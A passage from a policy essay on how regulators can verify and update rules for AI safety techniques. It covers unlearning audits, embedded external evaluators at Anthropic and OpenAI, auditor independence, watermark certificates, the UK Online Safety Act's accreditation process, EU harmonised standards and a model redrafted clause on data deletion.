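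The researchers call their main result an audit paradox. As people request more deletions, thorough unlearning damages the model more, so the company does it less thoroughly. Poor unlearning is easier to detect, so the auditor may do best by inspecting less. This happens only when fines are high and deletion requests are numerous. In a simulation with the highest fine tested, the auditor's best level of inspection began to fall once people had asked for 3.7% of the training data to be deleted. For the hospital, that would be 3,700 of its 100,000 patients. With low fines, the auditor should keep increasing inspections as requests rise.

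They also find that the auditor always gets a higher overall score by announcing the number of inspections in advance. This score combines the fines the auditor collects, minus its costs, with how thoroughly the company unlearns, so an auditor that cares enough about the money will announce fewer inspections and accept weaker deletion. The reported improvement of up to 2,549% over an older way of setting inspections is an increase in this score, not in deletion. A privacy authority would want to see the effect on deletion separately.

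Several assumptions favour the auditor:

- It always has the best test that is mathematically possible. Real tests of unlearning are much less reliable.
- Inspections are independent, so a second one is as informative as the first. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real tests on the same model may be related.
- It knows how much accuracy the company would lose by unlearning.
- False alarms are rare enough to ignore in the main analysis.

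If each inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a company that did retrain, and one failure is enough for a fine, then over ten independent inspections that company has about a 40% chance of being wrongly fined. An authority that inspects repeatedly therefore has to set a stricter threshold for each test or require a second, different test before it imposes a fine.

There is little practical evidence for the model. The experiments used a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images. Lin and colleagues also compare enforcement in the EU and China, but many things besides deletion requests could explain the differences they describe. The model is more useful for the simpler result that a company does best to ignore deletion requests if it expects no inspections. Any real chance of an inspection changes that. Higher fines also help, but each further increase helps less.

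### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

For the most advanced models, the evidence often consists of internal records that no company will publish in full. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by giving outside evaluators internal access. Since October 2026, six METR staff have worked in Anthropic's offices with employee-like access, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI announced its own arrangement that November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

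| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like for METR, less for the others | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports, and more limited rights for the others | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

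Anthropic gives one evaluator broad access, while OpenAI spreads the work over four organisations with defined tasks. Broad access makes it easier to find a problem that nobody thought to look for. Four evaluators are less likely to share a blind spot, but a serious problem could lie outside all four agreed scopes. OpenAI's earlier practice, described in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, was looser in that the company gave outside teams early versions of its models for open-ended testing with their own methods.

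Even a short redaction can remove the decisive evidence from a report. METR reported in November that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Delaying publication can do similar damage if the company releases the model before the report comes out.

METR handled redactions well in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, no information important to its conclusions was left out through redaction. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they know whether it mattered. A regulator could require the same statement in every report and read the unredacted version itself. This would protect trade secrets without leaving the company in control of the evidence.

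#### Is the evaluator independent?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

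The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of its objection. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's risk report in public is also some evidence of independence. But the essay's point about authority still stands, because Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors act for the government, and the bank can't end the arrangement.

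Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Those are good criteria, though an evaluator that needs a company's continued permission to do its work depends on it in another way. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also reduce the need to trust any particular evaluator, because another one could run them again. (Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself.)

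### Who pays for the proof?

If the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who finds serious faults may lose the next contract. The company can get a lenient report without asking for one by hiring the firm whose earlier reports caused the least trouble, and other auditors will notice. The White House Accord has this weakness because it lets each company choose its auditor.

A regulator can make companies pay for audits and still remove most of their influence over the auditor. It could collect a fee from each company, choose the auditor from an accredited list, and pay the auditor a fixed amount whatever the result. It could also have a second auditor repeat a random sample of the tests. This system takes longer to set up, and there may be too few evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models. Until there are more, an audit the company pays for directly is better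 than none, but the regulator should treat it as evidence from the company's side.

The expense of testing is hardest on small firms. A large provider can easily run 3,000 trials and hire people to attack its safeguards, but the same tests could cost a ten-person firm more than its product earns. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a small firm's detector can lead to as many false accusations against students as a large firm's.

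Many small firms build their products on a larger company's model, and they should be able to rely on that company's evidence for whatever they haven't changed. If a firm offers a chatbot based on Claude with the standard settings, Anthropic is in a far better position than the firm to test the watermark. The firm would need to test only its own changes, such as a tool that rewrites Claude's answers before users see them. But firms should not rely on evidence that doesn't cover how their product is used, as Workado did when it borrowed results for one kind of text to sell a tool for another.

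Regulators also have limited budgets, and one watermark laboratory could serve all 27 EU countries. It could write the test and keep the exact prompts secret until the day of the test. Companies would pay to run the test on their own systems under supervision, and national authorities could spend their money on surprise checks of products already in use.

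## How can a rule stay valid as the evidence changes?

A test result shows how a technique performed on the day of the test. If someone publishes a successful attack six months later, the wording of the rule determines whether companies can keep relying on the technique and who has to act.

### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A rule can name the method a company must use, set the result it must achieve, or require it to plan. Under a planning rule, the company identifies its own risks, decides what to do about them and keeps records that an inspector can check.

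| The rule | Example for a text watermark | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Names a method | "Use a watermark of this type" | The method weakens, or a better one appears |
| Sets a result | "Find 90% of marked passages after ordinary edits, and wrongly flag at most 1% of others" | Nobody can measure the result, or companies design for the test |
| Requires a management process | "Test each new model, record the weaknesses and correct them" | Companies produce the paperwork and change nothing |

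A rule that names a method works best if companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. A rule that sets a required result works best if the government can measure that result at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management rules where neither condition holds.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI products differ too much and change too quickly for regulators to rely mainly on fixed rules. They accept fixed rules for narrow, well-understood problems. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when someone asks how to harm themselves.

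All three kinds of rule work poorly when nobody can yet measure the result. If the rule names a method, companies can comply for years without anyone learning whether the method works. If it sets a result, the authority can't prove a breach, so it may enforce something easier to measure instead. Companies may then design for that measure, as Volkswagen did. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns against treating rules that set a result as a panacea, and advises regulators to look closely at how they would enforce each alternative.

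A management rule can at least require companies to look for problems. But an auditor may be able to confirm only that a plan exists. Coglianese and Crum warn that without auditing, some companies will just "go through the motions". A Massachusetts law required companies to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans or make them public. Even so, Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to plan for safety. Researchers could establish this because they could count emissions and illnesses, but nobody has a comparable count of personal data left in language models.

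A management rule is therefore a good first stage for an immature technique, provided it makes companies run comparable tests and report the results. The authority can later use those results to set a pass mark. One law can also combine all three kinds of rule. For AI-generated content, it could name a format for signed metadata, set a detection rate for watermarks, and require companies to study how people remove them.

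### Eight drafting devices

Legislators can also write a rule so that what it accepts can change without a new law.

#### Defining what counts

A rule can list the accepted methods in an annex that the regulator may replace. The US Federal Aviation Administration does something similar for small aeroplanes. Its rules set the required safety results, and manufacturers can follow an industry standard the agency has accepted or propose another method. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, considers the ability to change these methods over time a key benefit. But someone has to keep the annex current. The US health-data guidance still names an old encryption standard, even though it could have been updated without a new law.

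A rule can state the test, the opponent and the threshold together. US rules on child-resistant packaging do this unusually well. At least 80% of the children acting as opponents, who are aged about three and a half to four, must fail to open the package even after a demonstration, and 90% of older adults must be able to open it. The second requirement stops manufacturers from passing with a package that nobody can open, much as a limit on false positives stops a company from passing with a detector that flags everything. This approach is weaker for AI because attackers improve by learning from each other's published methods. Young children don't, so a threshold for packaging stays meaningful much longer than one for watermarks.

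If the rule has a feasibility exception, it should specify who decides whether the exception applies and when it ends. The EU restricts lead and several other substances in electronics, but the European Commission can exempt a use for which no practical substitute exists. Exemptions last at most five years for most products, and companies must apply to renew them. But an exemption continues while the Commission considers the application, so a slow decision can extend it long past its end date. An AI rule could avoid this by ending the exception on its end date unless the authority has already renewed it.

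#### Ending acceptance

A regulator can set an expiry date on its acceptance of a technique. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, required the phone and broadband price-comparison websites it accredited to renew after one year and then every 18 months, with spot checks every three months, according to WiredGov. An expiry date forces a review, but it isn't tied to when the technique fails. If researchers break a watermark one month into an 18-month term, an expiry date alone leaves it accepted for another 17 months.

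A duty to report known failures can reveal the problem sooner. US law requires companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when they learn that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. But a duty to report gives a careless company a reason not to investigate, since it can't report what it doesn't know, so companies also need a duty to test. Reports about AI techniques may also have to stay confidential for a while, because a description of how a filter failed can help people bypass it.

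US rules on hazardous chemicals require companies to update their safety procedures when their processes, the technology or the available knowledge changes. A change in knowledge is a weak trigger on its own because people can argue for years about whether it has happened. A rule on AI safety techniques would do better to name an event that others can confirm, such as two independent teams defeating the technique, and to state what happens if the regulator doesn't respond in time.

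#### Dealing with a failure

American meat and poultry plants already work under a fallback duty. They must set limits at critical points in production, such as a minimum cooking temperature. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, each plant must also plan for missing a limit. It has to find the cause, bring the process back under control, prevent a repeat and keep affected food off the market. Fallback duties for AI work best for systems the company still hosts, because a published model can't be held back as easily as food still in the plant.

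Transition periods give companies time to change products already in use. The EU gave companies four months to start marking the output of existing AI systems. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the regulation that created this period appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duty began. A company that had relied on the original date would have gained little from an extension that late. Transitions for existing products also give companies a reason to launch just before the deadline. The period should therefore be short when a technique has failed, but it can be longer when the only change is that a better one has appeared.

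### The UK's power to require "accredited technology"

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom order social media and search services to use "accredited technology" to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Parliament created this power before anyone had settled how accurate such tools needed to be. It therefore made Ofcom wait until a tool qualifies:

1. Ofcom advises the government on minimum standards of accuracy.
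2. The government approves and publishes the standards.
3. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits tools that meet them.
4. Ofcom can then order a particular service to use an accredited tool.

Before issuing an order, Ofcom must also get a report from an independent expert, warn the company and give it a chance to reply. Ofcom's *Regulatory Framework, Impact Assessment & Glossary* (2026) explains that the regulator must consider the effects on privacy, free expression and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would work. The order can apply for up to 36 months after the company's deadline for complying, and Ofcom must review compliance before the order ends. Ofcom has promised to consider technical feasibility, although the Act doesn't require it to.

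For child abuse material, Ofcom can also order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool that meets the standards. This puts some pressure on companies to improve the technology without letting them use a poor tool in the meantime. Ofcom must report each year on technology being developed to meet the standards, so Parliament can see whether progress has stalled.

The power has taken a long time to become usable. Ofcom confirmed in a February 2026 report that it had issued no orders because there were no approved standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its annual report on notices*. The UK government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, almost three years after the Act became law. Tools must next be accredited before Ofcom can order anyone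 to use a particular one.

#### What the standards measure

Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), which it sent to the government in May, sets pass marks but no maximum error rate. Developers answer questions about their tool's performance, fairness, robustness and maintenance. An assessor gives each answer five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence.

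The tool needs at least 80% of the points for its performance results, 40% for every other objective, 60% for each of the four areas and 60% overall. If there were five questions about performance, four top answers and one limited answer would earn 21 points out of 25, or 84%, which is enough. Three top answers and two limited ones would earn 68%, and the tool would fail.

The other objectives are easier to meet. One concerns threats, including deliberate attacks. If it also has five questions, a developer could reach 40% with full marks on two and none on the other three, though it would need good answers elsewhere to raise its robustness score to 60%. A tool could therefore qualify with large gaps in the evidence about attacks, which is probably the most important evidence for this kind of material.

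MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom had decided against mandatory independent testing. Such tests are difficult because somebody would have to obtain illegal material lawfully, make sure developers hadn't already used it to build their tools, and keep it up to date. But without independent tests, accreditation mainly shows that a developer has good evidence of its own.

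Accreditation also can't establish how a tool will perform in every product. Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* records concerns that a tool might work less well on older devices, and that an outside developer might be unable to test it on the service that will use it. Method evidence can't replace deployment evidence, so Ofcom would need to check the tool's results on the actual service after issuing an order.

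Holding back the power was still sensible, because a detection tool that makes many mistakes can expose innocent people's private messages and lead to false accusations. The delay was also easier to defend because companies had other duties in the meantime. Since March 2025, Ofcom's codes have included measures for certain services to compare images in public posts with known abuse images, using a more established technique.

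### Challenging a harmonised standard in the EU

The EU can withdraw legal credit from a technical standard without changing the law that relies on it. Harmonised standards give companies a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has published a reference to them in the Official Journal. Under the EU's standardisation regulation of 2012, a challenge works as follows:

1. A member state or the European Parliament tells the Commission that a standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover, and explains why in detail.
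2. The Commission consults the committee for the law concerned or, if there isn't one, experts in the field.
3. It decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. If it hasn't yet published the reference, it can refuse to do so.
4. It informs the standards body and can ask for a revision.

If the Commission withdraws the reference, companies can still follow the standard, but they lose the presumption. The Commission can also restrict the reference so that only part of the standard loses the presumption. For example, it could stop accepting a standard's test for resistance to deliberate attacks but continue to accept its test for ordinary errors.

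Under the AI Act, a national authority's action against an AI system can also lead to a challenge to a harmonised standard. If the fault turns out to lie in the standard, the Commission must apply the same procedure.

The procedure has two weaknesses when a technique is changing quickly. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and researchers who break a method can't formally object themselves. They have to persuade a government or the European Parliament to object for them.

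None of this yet helps with watermarks. Schmitt and colleagues found that the available international standards covered how organisations manage AI, how to assess trustworthiness and how to measure bias, but not how to design, embed or check a mark on AI output.

### A certificate for watermarks

Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate that could fill part of this gap. Before releasing a system, the provider would fix the versions of the model and detector, the kinds of text covered and the edits the watermark should survive. The certificate would then include the results of tests on separate data, even poor ones, and list any conditions the detector doesn't support. It would carry a validity date. It would have no official status under the AI Act and would not create a presumption of compliance.

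The detector would also issue a signed report for each text. The report would identify the certificate, state whether the certificate covers that kind of text, and give one of three results: the evidence supports the watermark's presence, it doesn't, or it is inconclusive.

The provider would set a separate limit for each kind of mistake, such as wrongly attributing at most 1% of unmarked texts and wrongly excluding at most 10% of marked ones. The detector then compares a new text's score with those of sample texts of known origin. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unmarked samples in each category, because fewer samples can't show whether a score is in the most extreme 1%.

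The categories matter. In the researchers' simulation, two groups of texts had the same length (about 1,600 tokens) and the same share of changed words (15%). The detector was inconclusive for about 5% of texts in the group where the model had more choice of words, and for 52% in the other. A certificate that gave only length and editing would not show this difference.

Chance can also move the real rate of false attribution away from the 1% target, typically by about 0.4 percentage points with 500 samples in a category. Delbianco and colleagues therefore want the certificate to report this variation as well as the target.

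The limits hold only while new texts resemble the samples. If the provider changes the model, the detector or the way it divides text into tokens, it has to recalibrate and issue a new version. It would also monitor scores between updates, since a gradual shift may mean that people have started editing the text differently.

The certificate would make a provider's claims much easier to check, but it wouldn't set a pass mark. Providers choose their own acceptance criteria, so one could hold an accurate certificate for a very weak watermark. Delbianco and colleagues also point out that the EU's Code lets providers restrict access to detectors that aren't yet reliable, which gives a provider that prefers to keep its detector private a reason not to improve it.

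### Redrafting a rule on unlearning

Suppose a law contains this sentence: "The provider shall remove personal data from the model by unlearning." It doesn't define success, require evidence, set an end date or say what happens if the method fails. A better version could read:

> 1. Within 12 months of a valid request, or sooner if the Annex requires, the provider shall ensure that every model it offers behaves like a model trained without the person's data, within the limits in the Annex. Until then, it shall block output that reveals the data.
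> 2. As evidence, the provider shall supply an independent auditor's confirmation that it applied a method listed in the Annex to the model now in use, and the results of the Annex's extraction test, run on that model by independent testers.
> 3. A method's listing expires after two years unless the authority renews it following new attempts to defeat the method. Providers may not use an expired method for new requests. If two independent teams recover data that a listed method should have removed, the authority shall suspend the listing within 30 days.
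> 4. If the authority suspends a listing, a provider that relied on it shall, within 14 days, report which models are affected and block output that reveals the data. Within six months, the provider shall apply another listed method or withdraw those models.
> 5. A provider that learns that a model still reveals the data shall tell the authority within three days. The authority shall not fine a provider for relying on a listed method in good faith.

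The periods are illustrative, and any shorter deadlines in privacy law would still apply. At first, the Annex would list only retraining from fresh weights without the person's data, because an auditor can check that procedure. The authority could add an approximate method after independent teams had compared it with retraining on similar models.

The extraction test is hard to run if everyone has deleted the record the testers need to look for. With the person's agreement, the auditor could keep a locked copy until the test is over. Otherwise, the company could plant invented records during training, delete them by the same method and let the testers look for those. Invented records would protect the person's privacy better but give less direct evidence about her own data.

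#### If someone breaks the method

Suppose the authority lists an approximate method on 1 March 2028, and the hospital uses it that May to remove a patient's record. On 1 February 2029, two teams show that a little further training brings deleted records back.

Under the original sentence, the hospital could argue that it had done the unlearning the law required. The patient might have to go to court to establish that failed unlearning didn't count. Under the new clause, the authority has to suspend the method by 3 March. The hospital then has two weeks to report the affected models and block the output, and until early September to retrain or withdraw the models. The patient doesn't have to prove that her own record came back.

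Because the hospital would pay for the second attempt, it might choose a stronger method at the start, or divide its training data so that it could later retrain only one part. But the clause would do little for the patient if the hospital had let others download the model. For models that a company plans to publish, the authority should require the evidence before publication and accept no method except retraining.

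#### If a better method appears

Suppose instead that the 2028 method still works, but in June 2029 researchers publish a cheaper one whose results are closer to those of retraining. Once other teams have confirmed the results, the authority can add the new method to the Annex and the hospital can use it straight away. The older method stays on the list until 1 March 2030, when the authority lets it expire for new requests. Past deletions remain valid because nobody has shown that they failed.

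The authority could also shorten the deadline in the Annex. Twelve months makes sense while companies have to wait for their next full training run, but not if they can remove a record in an afternoon. The original sentence would have allowed the new method, which is also a form of unlearning, but would have given companies no reason to switch. A law that named only retraining would have kept companies from using the new method until legislators amended the law.

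### Objections

Companies may reasonably object that they can't plan if a regulator can suspend an accepted method within 30 days. The redrafted clause only partly addresses this. A company would know the expiry date in advance, have six months to act after a suspension, and face no fine for having relied on the method honestly, but it still couldn't be sure that its investment would last. A rule that names a method permanently gives the company more certainty, but leaves the patient with the risk that her data is still in the model.

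Another objection is that if an annex refers to a technical standard, the private body that wrote the standard may end up deciding what the law means. The EU's Court of Justice has limited the delegation of discretionary powers since its *Meroni* judgment in 1958. In 2016 it held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. US federal agencies adopt a particular edition of an outside standard, so later editions don't become law automatically. This keeps the agency in control, but an old edition may stay in force.

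For unlearning, legislators could set the required result and the longest permitted deadline, and a public authority could decide how much information a model may reveal. Those are decisions about people's rights. Standards bodies could then write the procedure for measuring how much a model reveals. The authority should adopt each new version of the procedure itself and publish its reasons, so that people can challenge the decision in court.

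Small firms would find repeated testing expensive. A watermark certificate covering 24 languages, three text lengths, three levels of editing and two levels of word choice would have 432 categories. With 99 unmarked samples for each category, the provider would need almost 43,000 texts before it tested anything else. A small firm could cover fewer languages and state the limits of its certificate, or use the certificate of the company that supplies its model. Lower fees help too. Ofcom's price-comparison scheme charged not-for-profit and small websites £1,000 for their first accreditation instead of £11,500.

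Large companies could also use the system to keep competitors out. They can afford to send staff to every standards meeting, and they may favour tests that suit their own methods. Coglianese and Lazer note that companies usually know more than the government about how to achieve a result but lack a reason to share what they know, so a regulator can't simply exclude them. The regulator can instead let anyone propose a method or submit evidence against one, and refuse to make a single company's patented method the only option. Rivals might abuse that right to discredit a good method, so the regulator should have its own laboratory, or one with no stake in the outcome, reproduce the reported failure before it suspends the method.
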